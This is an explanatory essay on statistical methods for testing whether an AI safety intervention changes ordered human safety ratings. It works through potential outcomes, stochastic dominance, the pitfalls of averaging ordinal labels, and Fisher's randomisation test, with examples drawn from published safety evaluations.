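# Testing whether a safety intervention changes human ratings given as ordered labels

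## The experiment and the question it asks

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to an AI model so that its outputs will do less harm. It may be further training on how to answer risky requests, or a new set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A common way to find out whether the new version is safer than the old one is to ask people to rate each output from both versions with a label from a short ordered list, running from "clearly unsafe" to "fully acceptable". Comparing the two sets of ratings is difficult because the labels have an order but no distances between them, and because the two sets will nearly always differ somewhat by chance. Rank statistics avoid the need for distances by using only the order of the labels, and Fisher's randomisation test, which the statistician R. A. Fisher set out in 1935, accounts for differences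 due to chance.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety training method from researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply with or refuse a request depending on what the user seemed to intend. Under the new method, the reward depends on the output, which should be as helpful as possible within the safety rules. In one example, a user asks what battery, wiring and current are needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. A model trained the older way answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same question began more bluntly. A model trained the new way declined to give the figures and offered general guidance on standards and safety.

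The experiment compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training, so that comparison isolates the intervention. The second pair consisted of two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other ways, so a gap between them could have come from almost any of those differences.

### Why people rate the outputs, and what a label records

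Much of this grading is now automatic. In an addendum to the safety documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI used language models as graders to compare the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with its October update. But these graders check outputs against a policy the developer wrote, and people who have never seen the policy can supply a more independent view. Partly for this reason, Yuan and colleagues also recruited human reviewers, who judged outputs for 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers looked at each comparison. They saw the prompt and two outputs, in random order and without the models' names, and rated each output as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. The paper presents these ratings as a reflection of how the general public perceives safety, which slightly overstates how representative they are, since the reviewers came from a group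 with a strong record in knowledge work.

Other developers and researchers do much the same with different raters. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious distress, and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses from a new model than from an earlier one. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators scored three variants of each model on 30 prompts, on a scale from "completely unsafe" to "completely safe".

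Raters might use a four-label scale close to the one in the OpenAI study: clearly unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline acceptable, fully acceptable. Choosing a label is a judgement, and competent raters can judge the same text very differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists, after a joint training session, to rate the same 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. Agreement on the eight scales ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.40 counts as poor.

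The psychiatrists had reasons for disagreeing. On a scale for whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high rating required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. The other was satisfied if the response was not presented as therapy and pointed towards professional help. If a developer trained a model to add a one-sentence disclaimer to every answer, the strict psychiatrist's labels might rise sharply while the lenient one's might not change at all, and the labels would not show whether any patient was safer.

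More training reduces disagreement among raters but does not eliminate it. The clinicians behind *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which evaluated chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, still disagreed after their calibration sessions and concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective.

Despite this, two versions can still be compared fairly. A rater who is equally strict with both favours neither, provided that outputs are assigned to raters at random. But a change in labels is only evidence about safety, and it depends on the particular raters and prompts. The labels don't directly measure harm, which depends on what people go on to do with an output. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standard safety tests and found this gap throughout the field. It gives the example of a toxicity score,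 which can be halved without halving the harm to users.

### Two potential labels, one of them missing

Suppose the developer has four prompts and can collect only one rating for each. In a randomised experiment, the developer assigns each prompt to a version by chance, using a shuffled list or a computer's random draw, for example. Whatever is assigned to a version is the unit of the experiment. Here the unit is a prompt; in other designs it is a rater or a single rating task.

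Each unit has two potential labels, the one it would receive if the old version answered and the one it would receive if the new version answered. Both are fixed before the experiment begins.

| Prompt | Label under the old version | Label under the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How to ignite a firework charge from a distance | clearly unsafe | borderline acceptable |
| 2. What methods car thieves use | borderline unsafe | fully acceptable |
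| 3. How to find an old classmate's home address | borderline acceptable | borderline acceptable |
| 4. How to open a neighbour's lock | fully acceptable | borderline acceptable |

The new version does better on prompts 1 and 2, the same on prompt 3 and worse on prompt 4. Perhaps the old version refused to discuss the neighbour's lock, while the new one makes some general remarks about locks that the rater would rather not see. Using automatic graders, Yuan and colleagues also found a small decline in safety in the controlled pair on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, although the overall results were favourable.

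The experimenter never sees this table. Say the draw sends prompts 1 and 2 to the new version and prompts 3 and 4 to the old one. Then half of the entries vanish:

| Prompt | Version that answers | Label under the old version | Label under the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firework charge | new | ? | borderline acceptable |
| 2. Car thieves | new | ? | fully acceptable |
| 3. Classmate's address | old | borderline acceptable | ? |
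| 4. Neighbour's lock | old | fully acceptable | ? |

Each version received one "borderline acceptable" and one "fully acceptable", so the observed labels show no difference between them, although three of the four prompts would have received a different label from the other version. If each prompt had been assigned to the other version, the old version would have received "clearly unsafe" and "borderline unsafe", and the new one two labels of "borderline acceptable". The new version would then have looked convincingly better, even though its labels came from the two prompts it did not improve.

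The effect of an intervention on a unit is a comparison of two potential outcomes, at least one of which is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a phrase that Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, trace to a 1986 paper by Paul Holland. They treat all of causal inference as a missing data problem. The outcomes don't have to be numbers. Volfovsky, Airoldi and Rubin (2015), in *Causal inference for ordinal outcomes*, apply the same framework to outcomes that have an order but no meaningful scale, such as levels of pain or schooling.

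Having the same person rate both outputs for every prompt, as the OpenAI reviewers did, yields more information but does not fill the gaps, because the second rating comes from someone who has already read the first output and may judge by contrast with it. Strictly, a prompt shown to a fresh rater and the same prompt shown to a rater who has just seen the other answer are two different units. The four-row table also requires that a prompt's label not depend on which version answered the other prompts. A rater who has just read five alarming outputs may go easy on the sixth, in which case the table needs more than two columns. We also simplify by assuming that each version has one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas many models word their answer differently every time.

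There are six ways to choose two of the four prompts for the new version, and a fair draw makes all six equally likely. A random draw can still produce a misleading split, but it prevents anyone's preferences from determining the split. An employee who sends the awkward prompts to the old version, from bias or habit, can produce the flattering result every time. With a random draw, that result comes up one time in six, and with hundreds of prompts such lopsided draws become very rare. The experimenter knows how the draw works and can therefore calculate how rare they are, and the statistical test is based on that calculation.

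### Null hypotheses, p-values and false rejections

A null hypothesis is a specific assumption, usually that the intervention has no effect of some stated kind, which the experimenter adopts for the sake of argument and tests against the data. The experimenter does this with a test statistic, a single number computed from the data that tends to be larger when the assumption is wrong in the way the experimenter cares about.

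In a larger experiment with 200 prompts, 100 for each version, the old version receives 30 labels of "clearly unsafe" and the new version 20. A simple test statistic is the gap between these counts, which is 10. If the choice of version makes no difference to any label, the gap must come from the random draw, which happened to give the old version more of the prompts that lead to this label. Under this assumption, a random draw would produce a gap of 10 or more in the new version's favour about 7 times in 100, and this proportion, 0.07, is the p-value. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar informally describe a p-value as the probability, under a specified model, of a summary of the data at least as extreme as the observed one.

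A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if the null hypothesis were true. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a limit fixed in advance, most often 0.05. A false rejection occurs when the null hypothesis is true but an unlucky draw produces a small p-value anyway. Here, that could mean reporting an effect for an intervention that has none. With a valid test and a limit of 0.05, an average of at most 5 in 100 experiments with a true null hypothesis will end in a false rejection.

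People often misread p-values, and Wasserstein and Lazar list the usual errors. The 0.07 in the example is not a 7 per cent chance that the intervention does nothing. It also doesn't measure how large or important the effect is, because a trivial effect can produce a tiny p-value if there are enough ratings. A large p-value doesn't show that there is no effect, either. In the four-prompt experiment, for example, the visible labels were perfectly balanced even though three of the four prompts had different labels under the two versions.

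### Any change, an overall improvement, and its size

"The intervention changed the ratings" can answer three different questions: whether any label changed, whether labels improved overall, and by how much.

Whether any label changed is a question about individual units. The matching null hypothesis, called the sharp null, is that every unit's two potential labels are the same. It is false if even one prompt's labels differ, in either direction. In the four-prompt table, the prompt about the neighbour's lock would be enough to make it false, because the new version does worse there.

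Labels can improve overall even if some get worse. An overall improvement requires some label to change, but a change does not imply an overall improvement. For example, an intervention might move 50 prompts up by one label and 50 comparable prompts down by one, which is arguably no improvement overall. Testing for overall improvement therefore requires a hypothesis about a summary over all units. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) similarly distinguishes sharp hypotheses, which fix every unit's outcomes, from weak ones, which fix only averages. Choosing a summary for ordered labels takes some thought because, as Volfovsky and colleagues point out, the average of more than two ordered categories is not well defined.

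The estimated size of a change can depend heavily on how one summarizes the ratings. In the controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the share of outputs in the two upper categories rose from 87 to 90 per cent, and the paper describes the two models as matched on safety by that measure. The share of outputs with the lowest label fell by a third. The average rating, with the labels coded 0, 1, 2 and 3, rose from 2.51 to 2.57, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. A reader could conclude from these three summaries of the same ratings that the new training made no real difference, a barely visible one, or a large one. The average also requires the assumption that adjacent labels are one unit apart.

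## What labels with an order but no distances allow one to say

Scoring the four labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the step from "clearly unsafe" to "borderline unsafe" the same size as the step from "borderline acceptable" to "fully acceptable", but the wording of the labels doesn't justify treating these steps as equal. The scores 0, 2, 2.5 and 3 keep the labels in the same order, and so do 0, 1, 2 and 100. Replacing the labels with numbers that keep their order is called an order-preserving recoding. A conclusion that follows from the order alone must hold under every such recoding.

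In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens built a theory of measurement on the idea that different sets of numbers can represent the same thing equally well, as inches and centimetres do for length. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts his argument that researchers should use only statistics that do not change when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. The kind of scale determines which replacements are legitimate. According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), interval data, such as temperatures, allow only a change of unit and zero point, while ordinal data allow any change that preserves the order. Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, applies the same test to sentences. "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" needs no unit because it is true in inches exactly when it is true in centimetres, but "Ada is three taller than Boris" is meaningless without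 one because three inches are not three feet.

"The new version has the higher average label" can fail in the same way. Suppose raters label 100 outputs from each version:

| Label | Old version | New version | Equal steps | Unequal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clearly unsafe | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| borderline unsafe | 10 | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| borderline acceptable | 60 | 50 | 2 | 2.5 |
| fully acceptable | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 |

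With equal steps, the old version has a mean of 1.90 and the new one 1.88, so the intervention seems to have done slight harm. With the unequal steps, the same labels give means of 2.30 and 2.41, so it seems to have helped. The only difference is that the second set of scores makes the step out of "clearly unsafe" four times as large as the next step, which may suit a developer who worries mostly about the worst outputs.

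More ratings would not settle which version did better. If the same proportions held over 50,000 independent ratings of each version, the new version would be about four standard errors behind with equal steps and about 26 ahead with the unequal steps. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result, so chance could hardly explain either gap. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced in public rankings of language models produces systematic inversions that no amount of data will correct.

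The median label, the one in the middle when all the outputs are ranked by label, stays the same under any recoding of the labels that preserves their order. Here it is "borderline acceptable" for both versions, so comparing medians shows none of the change.

### Better at every cut

A cut divides the scale into the labels below a point and the labels at or above it. Four labels have three cuts, and the example looks like this when we count the outputs that reach each one:

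| Cut | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| borderline unsafe or better | 90 | 98 |
| borderline acceptable or better | 80 | 70 |
| fully acceptable | 20 | 20 |

These counts explain the reversal. Any set of scores consists of a starting value and three steps, one for each cut, and an output earns the step for every cut it reaches. The mean is therefore the starting value plus each step multiplied by the share of outputs that reach it. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), a paper on algorithmic fairness, uses this rearrangement in a proof. If the steps are a, b and c, from the bottom of the scale upwards, then

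new mean − old mean = 0.08a − 0.10b + 0c.

Equal steps of 1 between labels give a difference of −0.02, and steps of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.11. The new version scores higher whenever the first step is more than 1.25 times the second. The two sets of scores disagree because they assume different answers to how much worse a clearly unsafe output is than a borderline unsafe one, relative to the second step.

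If one version does at least as well at every cut and better at one or more, it stochastically dominates the other and has the higher mean under every order-preserving recoding. Every step is positive, so every term in the difference between the means is zero or positive, and at least one is positive. The converse also holds. If the new version is ahead at one cut and behind at another, a large enough step at the first cut gives it the higher mean, and a large enough step at the second gives it the lower mean. Order alone can therefore rank two means exactly when one version dominates the other. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives the general form of this equivalence.

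Suppose the new version had instead received the four labels, from lowest to highest, 2, 18, 60 and 20 times. Then 98 of its ratings would be at or above the second label, 80 at or above the third, and 20 at the fourth, so it would dominate the old version. Its mean would be higher by 0.08 with equal steps between the labels and by 0.16 with the unequal ones. A version that dominates has the higher mean under any scores that rise with the labels, but the size of the difference depends on the scores.

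*Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) argues that anyone asking whether a new treatment is better than an old one should look for dominance rather than compare means. Dominance is a demanding standard, and in the original example neither version meets it. The order supports only a mixed report, with 8 fewer clearly unsafe outputs per 100 but also 10 fewer that are at least borderline acceptable. This is more informative than either mean because it shows both what the intervention improved and what it made worse.

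Dominance compares two collections of labels, so one version can dominate even if some individual units get worse. In the four-prompt table of potential labels, the new version reaches the three cuts 4, 4 and 1 times, and the old version reaches them 3, 2 and 1 times. The new version therefore dominates, although the prompt about the neighbour's lock drops from "fully acceptable" to "borderline acceptable". Dominance in the labels also does not settle which version has the higher average on some hidden continuous scale behind them. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) examines this problem for surveys of happiness.

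### Average and constant effects

In most experiments with numerical outcomes, researchers estimate an average effect, which is the average over all units of the outcome under the new treatment minus the outcome under the old one. Volfovsky and colleagues reject this for ordered labels because subtraction assumes a scale, with a rise from the first label to the second counting the same as a rise from the third to the fourth. They object to subtracting one median from the other for the same reason, though reporting the two medians side by side is harmless.

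With only two labels, the problem disappears because the average of a yes-or-no outcome is a proportion. Each cut between adjacent labels turns the four labels into a yes-or-no outcome, so each cut has its own average effect. In the worked example, these effects are a gain of 8 percentage points, a loss of 10 and no change. The order of the labels doesn't determine how to add these effects up.

A constant effect is also harder to define for ordered labels. With numerical outcomes, a researcher can assume that the treatment adds the same amount to every unit and fill in each missing outcome by adding or subtracting that amount. Assuming that every output rises by one label treats the steps between labels as equal, and an output that is already fully acceptable cannot rise. Restricting the rise to the worst outputs doesn't help much. Suppose the intervention lifts every clearly unsafe output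 to borderline unsafe and leaves the others unchanged. If a rater labels a new-version output "borderline unsafe", the old version might have received either of the two lowest labels on that prompt, and the experimenter cannot tell which. Volfovsky and colleagues therefore have to specify probabilities and consider many possible completed tables instead of one.

They suggest two replacements. One is a measure of distance between the two sets of label shares. It stays the same when the labels are recoded, but a plain distance doesn't show the direction of the change. In the worked example, the shares of the four labels differ by 8, 18, 10 and 0 points, and would differ by the same amounts if the versions swapped places. The other is a set of conditional summaries, such as the median new-version label among the prompts on which the old version would be clearly unsafe. Such a summary would be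 useful to a safety team, but it depends on both potential labels of the same unit, which nobody can observe together, so it requires an assumption about how the two are related.

An example from Volfovsky and colleagues shows how much an estimate can depend on the assumed correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. They took 835 working men from a 1994 American survey and compared the education of those who had a parent with a college degree and those who did not. (Nobody assigned parents at random, so this illustrates the method and is not strong evidence about parents.) In the first group, 64 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 24 per cent in the second, and a larger share of the first group also reached every other level of education. For men who would not have finished high school without a graduate parent, the estimated median education with one was a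 bachelor's degree under a weak assumed correlation, but a high school diploma under stronger ones. Volfovsky and colleagues call the analysis only mildly sensitive to the correlation, which is fair for most of their estimates but not for this one. The exception is important here because the men at the bottom of the scale correspond to the outputs that matter most for safety.

### OpenAI's safety ratings with and without the scores

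Yuan and colleagues' human ratings show how much of a real safety result rests on numerical scores. The researchers randomly sampled 2,000 prompts, ranging from harmless to openly malicious, from ChatGPT traffic about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of outputs. They rated both outputs for the risk of enabling harm, using four labels scored from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). They also chose the more helpful output and the one that better balanced helpfulness and harm, and gave written reasons.

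| | Controlled pair: older training | Controlled pair: new training | Released pair: o3 | Released pair: GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with one of the two upper labels | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Change in the share with the lowest label | | down 33% | | down 50% |
| Mean score (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The researchers compared the means with Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between two means by its standard error and allows the two groups to differ in spread. The gaps of 0.060 and 0.128 are about 4.9 and 8.7 standard errors, both with p-values below 0.001. The test treats the two sets of ratings as independent, although the same reviewers rated both outputs. All of these figures depend on the scores assigned to the labels, and so does the impression that the gain was about twice as large in the released pair as in the controlled one. Measured by the share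 of outputs in the two upper labels, the gains were 5 and 3 points.

The other two rows of the table need no scores, because each divides the labels into two groups at a single cut. The results depend on where the researchers placed that cut, so a team that accepted only the top label as safe would report different percentages. The paper's conclusion that the new models' mistakes were less severe also holds without scores. In the controlled pair, outputs with either of the two lower labels became about a quarter less common, while those with the lowest label became a third less common. The share of failures that were clearly unsafe therefore fell by roughly an eighth. In the released pair, it fell by roughly a quarter.

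Apart from rounding, GPT-5 Thinking dominated o3 in these ratings, so no order-preserving recoding of the labels would put o3 ahead. When the labels are scored 0 to 3, the mean is the sum of the shares of outputs that reach each of the three cuts. This sum was 0.128 higher for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. The middle cut contributed about 0.05 of the difference. The lowest cut contributed at most about 0.075, because at most 15 per cent of o3's outputs had the lowest label and that share halved with GPT-5 Thinking. Together these two cuts account for at most about 0.125, so the share of outputs with the top label can hardly have fallen.

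Dominance is slightly less certain in the controlled pair, which is the better test of the intervention. The middle cut contributed about 0.03 of the 0.060. Unsafe outputs made up 13 per cent of the older model's outputs. If more than about 9 per cent of its outputs had the lowest label, the fall in that label would account for more than the remaining 0.03, and the share with the top label must have dropped a little. Yuan and colleagues describe the whole distribution as moving towards the safe end in both pairs. If that includes the top label, dominance holds here as well.

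The reviewers' direct choices between two outputs avoid the problem, because such choices require only an order. In the controlled comparisons, reviewers found the new model more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the old one 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. For the released pair, the figures were 56 and 32 per cent.

### Raters who use the labels differently

An order-preserving recoding applies the same numbers to everybody's labels. Raters can also differ in what they mean by a label, and a common set of scores hides this. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, models these differences. In its model, each item i has an unobservable true severity V_i, which rater j perceives as f_j(V_i), where the function f_j is specific to that rater. For every k, the probability that the rater gives a score of k or higher never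 falls as perceived severity rises. The study's scale runs upwards from "not harmful", the opposite direction to the one used here.

This model does not assume that all raters share a calibrated scale, as the standard models from educational testing do. Even so, if the new version's outputs are less severe overall, in the sense of dominance, its labels will be at least as good at every cut for every rater. The same holds for the pooled labels if the same mix of raters labels both versions. The reverse inference is weaker because pooled labels can show dominance even when one group of raters sees a deterioration.

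Mishra and colleagues then asked how well a group's scores track severity, which they split into ordering and discrimination. Ordering means that a higher score should go with a higher chance that the item really is unsafe. Discrimination means that unsafe items should receive higher scores than safe ones. Because true severity can't be observed, they used as a stand-in either the verdict of trained raters who followed written guidelines or the judgement of all the other crowd raters.

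The first dataset contained AI-generated images, which crowd raters scored from 0 to 4. Judged against the trained raters' verdicts, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst at ordering but about as well as others at discrimination. Among East Asian raters, for example, the proportion of images that the trained raters called unsafe did not rise consistently as the group's most common score went from 1 to 3. When the groups were judged against the other crowd raters instead, groups of Black raters did worst at both ordering and discrimination, which had not happened with the trained raters. The second dataset contained 107,620 online comments scored for toxicity. In that dataset, groups for whom religion was important did worse at ordering, and groups aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results.

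A group can get a low result without rating carelessly. Black raters may notice harms that most of the crowd misses, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that the written guidelines covered such harms better than the crowd's collective judgement did. They also ask others not to use their measures to exclude anyone. But the findings weaken the case for treating the steps between labels as equal. If, for some raters, a rise from 1 to 3 is weak evidence of greater severity by a given standard, a mean that counts it as two full points measures something other than severity by that standard. When comparing two versions, it makes sense to look at the cuts within each group of raters as well as in the pool.

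### The case for treating the labels as numbers

Most researchers convert ordered labels to numbers anyway. *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (Sönning, 2024) describes a review of 4,441 linguistics publications in which the vast majority of researchers who handled ratings did this, and almost all of these used equally spaced integers. This is reasonable because a mean is easy to calculate and explain, and it uses every label, whereas dividing the labels into two groups ignores any movement within each group. Standard methods can also adjust a mean for strict raters or difficult prompts and calculate an uncertainty interval for it.

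*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these advantages. Six senior diabetes clinicians answered patients' questions about glucose readings, then rated one another's answers and those of an AI system without knowing which were which. Three clinicians rated each of 288 answers on six qualities, from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the ratings as "approximately continuous", citing common practice in health research, and fitted a model that allowed for differences between raters and between cases. The AI system averaged 4.37 and the clinicians 3.58. The largest gap was in empathy, at 1.06 points.

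A sensible recoding seems unlikely to overturn a result like that. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) re-examined a large collection of published estimates about wellbeing, which nearly always come from ordered survey answers. For about 60 per cent of them, some order-preserving recoding could reverse the sign. But plausible recodings almost never reversed estimates that were originally statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Individual studies also often reach the same result whether or not they assume distances between the labels. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated how well short descriptions fitted concepts inside a language model. Descriptions written by an AI system scored higher than human ones on the mean (3.98 against 3.50), on the share of ratings of 4 or 5 (79 against 63 per cent), and in a model that used only the order of the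 ratings.

Scores can also express how much worse one label is than another, which order leaves out. A developer may believe that one clearly unsafe output is as bad as ten borderline ones, and has to decide which version to release even when neither dominates. Scores don't have to be equally spaced, and scores that reflect harm may be better. Developers already make such judgements in training, so it would be odd to forbid them in evaluation. For example, the method of Yuan and colleagues gives each output a safety score between 0 and 1, with intermediate values for borderline violations, and multiplies it by a helpfulness score.

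The argument about harm is sound­, but it supports a narrower practice than the usual one.

Scores that express a judgement about harm are the developer's own, and readers who weigh harms differently can reject them. The developer should therefore choose the scores before seeing the ratings, publish them, and state how far they could change without changing the conclusion. In the worked example, the developer could say that the new version is better for anyone who thinks the step out of "clearly unsafe" is more than 1.25 times as large as the next step. The scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 are rarely justified in this way.

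Reversals were rare under plausible recodings in the evidence about wellbeing, but that finding transfers poorly to safety because very unequal steps are plausible for harm. A safety intervention may also target the worst outputs in particular and turn some good answers into mediocre ones. The counts can then cross, with one version ahead at one cut and behind at another.

Guo and colleagues treated safety differently. Their raters flagged each answer as raising no concern, a minor concern or a major one, and the researchers only tabulated these flags because so few answers raised a concern. Major concerns made up 3 of 432 ratings for each source, and an average would have hidden them. Their check on the main result depends more on the scores than it appears to. It used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the sizes of the differences within pairs, and comparing those sizes requires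 distances between the labels.

The dispute over averaging ordered labels is almost a century old, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which firmly opposes the practice. The same dispute arose in research on computer-generated text. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) reports that the field's earliest shared competitions used continuous scales because raters might not see the steps between labels as equal, but ordinal scales became popular anyway. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) defended means by quoting a methodologist's assurance that researchers could use them "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) found in simulations that models built for ordered labels were better at detecting small differences between systems. The statistical point still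 applies, although the systems in those studies are long obsolete.

Mayo-Wilson proposes a compromise between the two camps. If the means of two sets of ratings differ, the sets must differ, whatever scores the labels are given. But that fact alone does not justify a claim about safety, satisfaction, or whatever else the ratings stand for. A mean can therefore help to show that the version affected the labels, even when it cannot show which version is better. For this purpose, badly chosen scores only make a difference easier to miss. In the worked example, equally spaced scores shrink the gap between the means to 0.02, although the two versions' shares of "borderline unsafe" differ by 18 percentage points.

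## The sharp null and Fisher's randomisation test

To test whether the new version changed any labels, the experimenter begins by supposing that it changed none. If Y_i(old) and Y_i(new) stand for unit i's two potential labels, the sharp null is

Y_i(new) = Y_i(old) for every unit i.

The sharp null doesn't require a scale, or even an order, because it only concerns whether two labels are the same. Volfovsky and colleagues point out that "no effect" means the same thing for ordered labels as for numbers, which is not true of "a constant effect".

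The sharp null also supplies every missing potential label. In the four-prompt experiment, the old version's answer about the neighbour's lock received "fully acceptable", so under the sharp null the new version's answer would have received "fully acceptable" too. The other three question marks in that table also become copies of the label beside them. Three of the four copies are wrong, but the experimenter cannot know this. The completed table shows what each possible draw would have produced if the sharp null were true.

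The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits the name to the statistician Donald Rubin, who in 1980 called the hypothesis sharp because it determines all the potential outcomes from the observed ones. With eight prompts and four labels, there are 4^8, or 65,536, ways to fill in the eight missing labels, and the sharp null allows only one. A looser hypothesis, such as "some labels improved", allows many. The strictness of the sharp null makes the calculation possible, though critics find the hypothesis too strict to be believable.

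### Fisher's eight cups of tea

Fisher explained his test in 1935 with the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher's *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), a reprint of that account, describes eight cups, four made each way, which she tastes in random order. She knows there are four of each kind and has to sort them into two groups. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 ordered choices, divided by the 24 ways to order each four), so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of getting every cup right. According to Imai's lecture *Permutation Test* (2021), the woman got them all right.

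If she had made one mistake in each group, her choice would have been one of the 16 with that score. Fisher would have added the one perfect choice, giving a probability of 17 in 70. He included better results because a rare result is poor evidence of skill if guessing often produces a better one.

Fisher's null hypothesis was that the order of pouring had no influence on the woman's judgements. He insisted that a null hypothesis be exact, "free from vagueness and ambiguity", because the test's probabilities are calculated from it. The claim that she can taste the difference is not exact, because it doesn't specify how often she would be right. Fisher did not use potential outcomes here, and *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (2014) says he apparently ignored them for many years. The equation at the start of this section is Rubin's later version.

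### Eight outputs, worked by hand

Replace the cups with prompts and the order of pouring with the choice of version. A developer has eight prompts, draws four of them at random for the new version and gives the other four to the old one. A rater labels the eight outputs. With A for "clearly unsafe", B for "borderline unsafe", C for "borderline acceptable" and D for "fully acceptable", the labels are:

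| Version | Labels |
|---|---|
| New | B, D, D, D |
| Old | A, A, B, C |

The new version may look better only because the draw gave it the easier prompts. To find out how often the draw alone would make it look this good, the developer needs a test statistic. A common one for ordered labels is the rank sum. The developer ranks all eight outputs from worst to best, gives tied outputs the average of the ranks they occupy, and adds up the ranks of the new version's outputs.

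| Label | Number of outputs | Ranks they occupy | Midrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 6, 7 and 8 | 7 |

The new version's sum is 3.5 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 24.5. The old version has the remaining 11.5, and an even split would give each version 18.

Under the sharp null, each prompt would get the same label whichever version answered it. The developer can therefore hold the eight labels fixed, list all 70 ways of choosing four prompts for the new version, and calculate the rank sum for each. The list has to match the method used to assign the prompts. If the developer had tossed a coin for each prompt instead of choosing exactly four, the list would contain 256 assignments.

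| New version's rank sum | Number of assignments |
|---|---|
| 26 | 1 |
| 24.5 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 8 |
| 21 | 3 |
| 20.5 | 6 |
| 19 | 15 |
| 17 or less | 35 |

Three assignments give 24.5 or more: the actual one, the one that swaps the two prompts labelled B, and the one that gives the new version the C instead of a B. The p-value is their share of the 70 possible assignments, 3/70, or 0.043.

This is a one-sided p-value because it counts only results that favour the new version. A two-sided test also counts sums at least as far below 18, which here means 11.5 or less. There are three of those as well, so the two-sided p-value is 6/70, or 0.086. With a limit of 0.05, the developer would reject the sharp null in the one-sided test but not in the two-sided one, so they must choose the test before seeing the labels. The two-sided test is usually better for a safety intervention because the developer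 would also want to know if it had made the outputs worse.

Ties need care when there are only four labels. Volfovsky and colleagues describe the last step of the procedure as counting only the assignments with a strictly larger statistic. In this example, that would leave out both assignments with a sum of 24.5, including the one that happened, and give a p-value of 1/70. The test would also reject far too often. A sum of 22.5 would have a p-value of 3/70, so the developer would reject the sharp null for any of the 11 assignments with a sum of at least 22.5, giving a false-rejection rate of 16 per cent instead of 5.

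In this example, any scores that keep the labels in order would give the same p-values. Three Ds and a C always have the highest total, and three Ds and a B come next, so the same three assignments have totals at least as high as the real one's. With more prompts and more mixed results, different scores usually give somewhat different p-values. The test is still valid, because the scores are used only to compute the statistic. *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025) describes statistics of this kind, with weights that the investigator sets in advance.

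### Why false rejections stay below the limit

Suppose the sharp null is true and the developer rejects it when the p-value is at most 0.05. The eight labels and the list of 70 rank sums are then the same whichever assignment is drawn. Among the assignments that would lead to rejection, take one with the lowest rank sum. Its p-value is the share of all 70 assignments with a rank sum at least as high, and this share is at most 5 per cent because the assignment leads to rejection. Every other assignment that leads to rejection also has a rank sum at least as high, so it is counted in that share. Since the draw makes all 70 assignments equally likely, the chance of a false rejection is at most 5 per cent.

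The proof holds for 8 prompts as well as for 8,000. It doesn't assume that the labels follow a bell curve or that the prompts are a random sample. Welch's t-test, which Yuan and colleagues used, generally relies on an approximation that improves as the number of ratings grows. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests*, give a similar proof, with a general version that allows outcomes of any kind, including labels with no defined distances between them.

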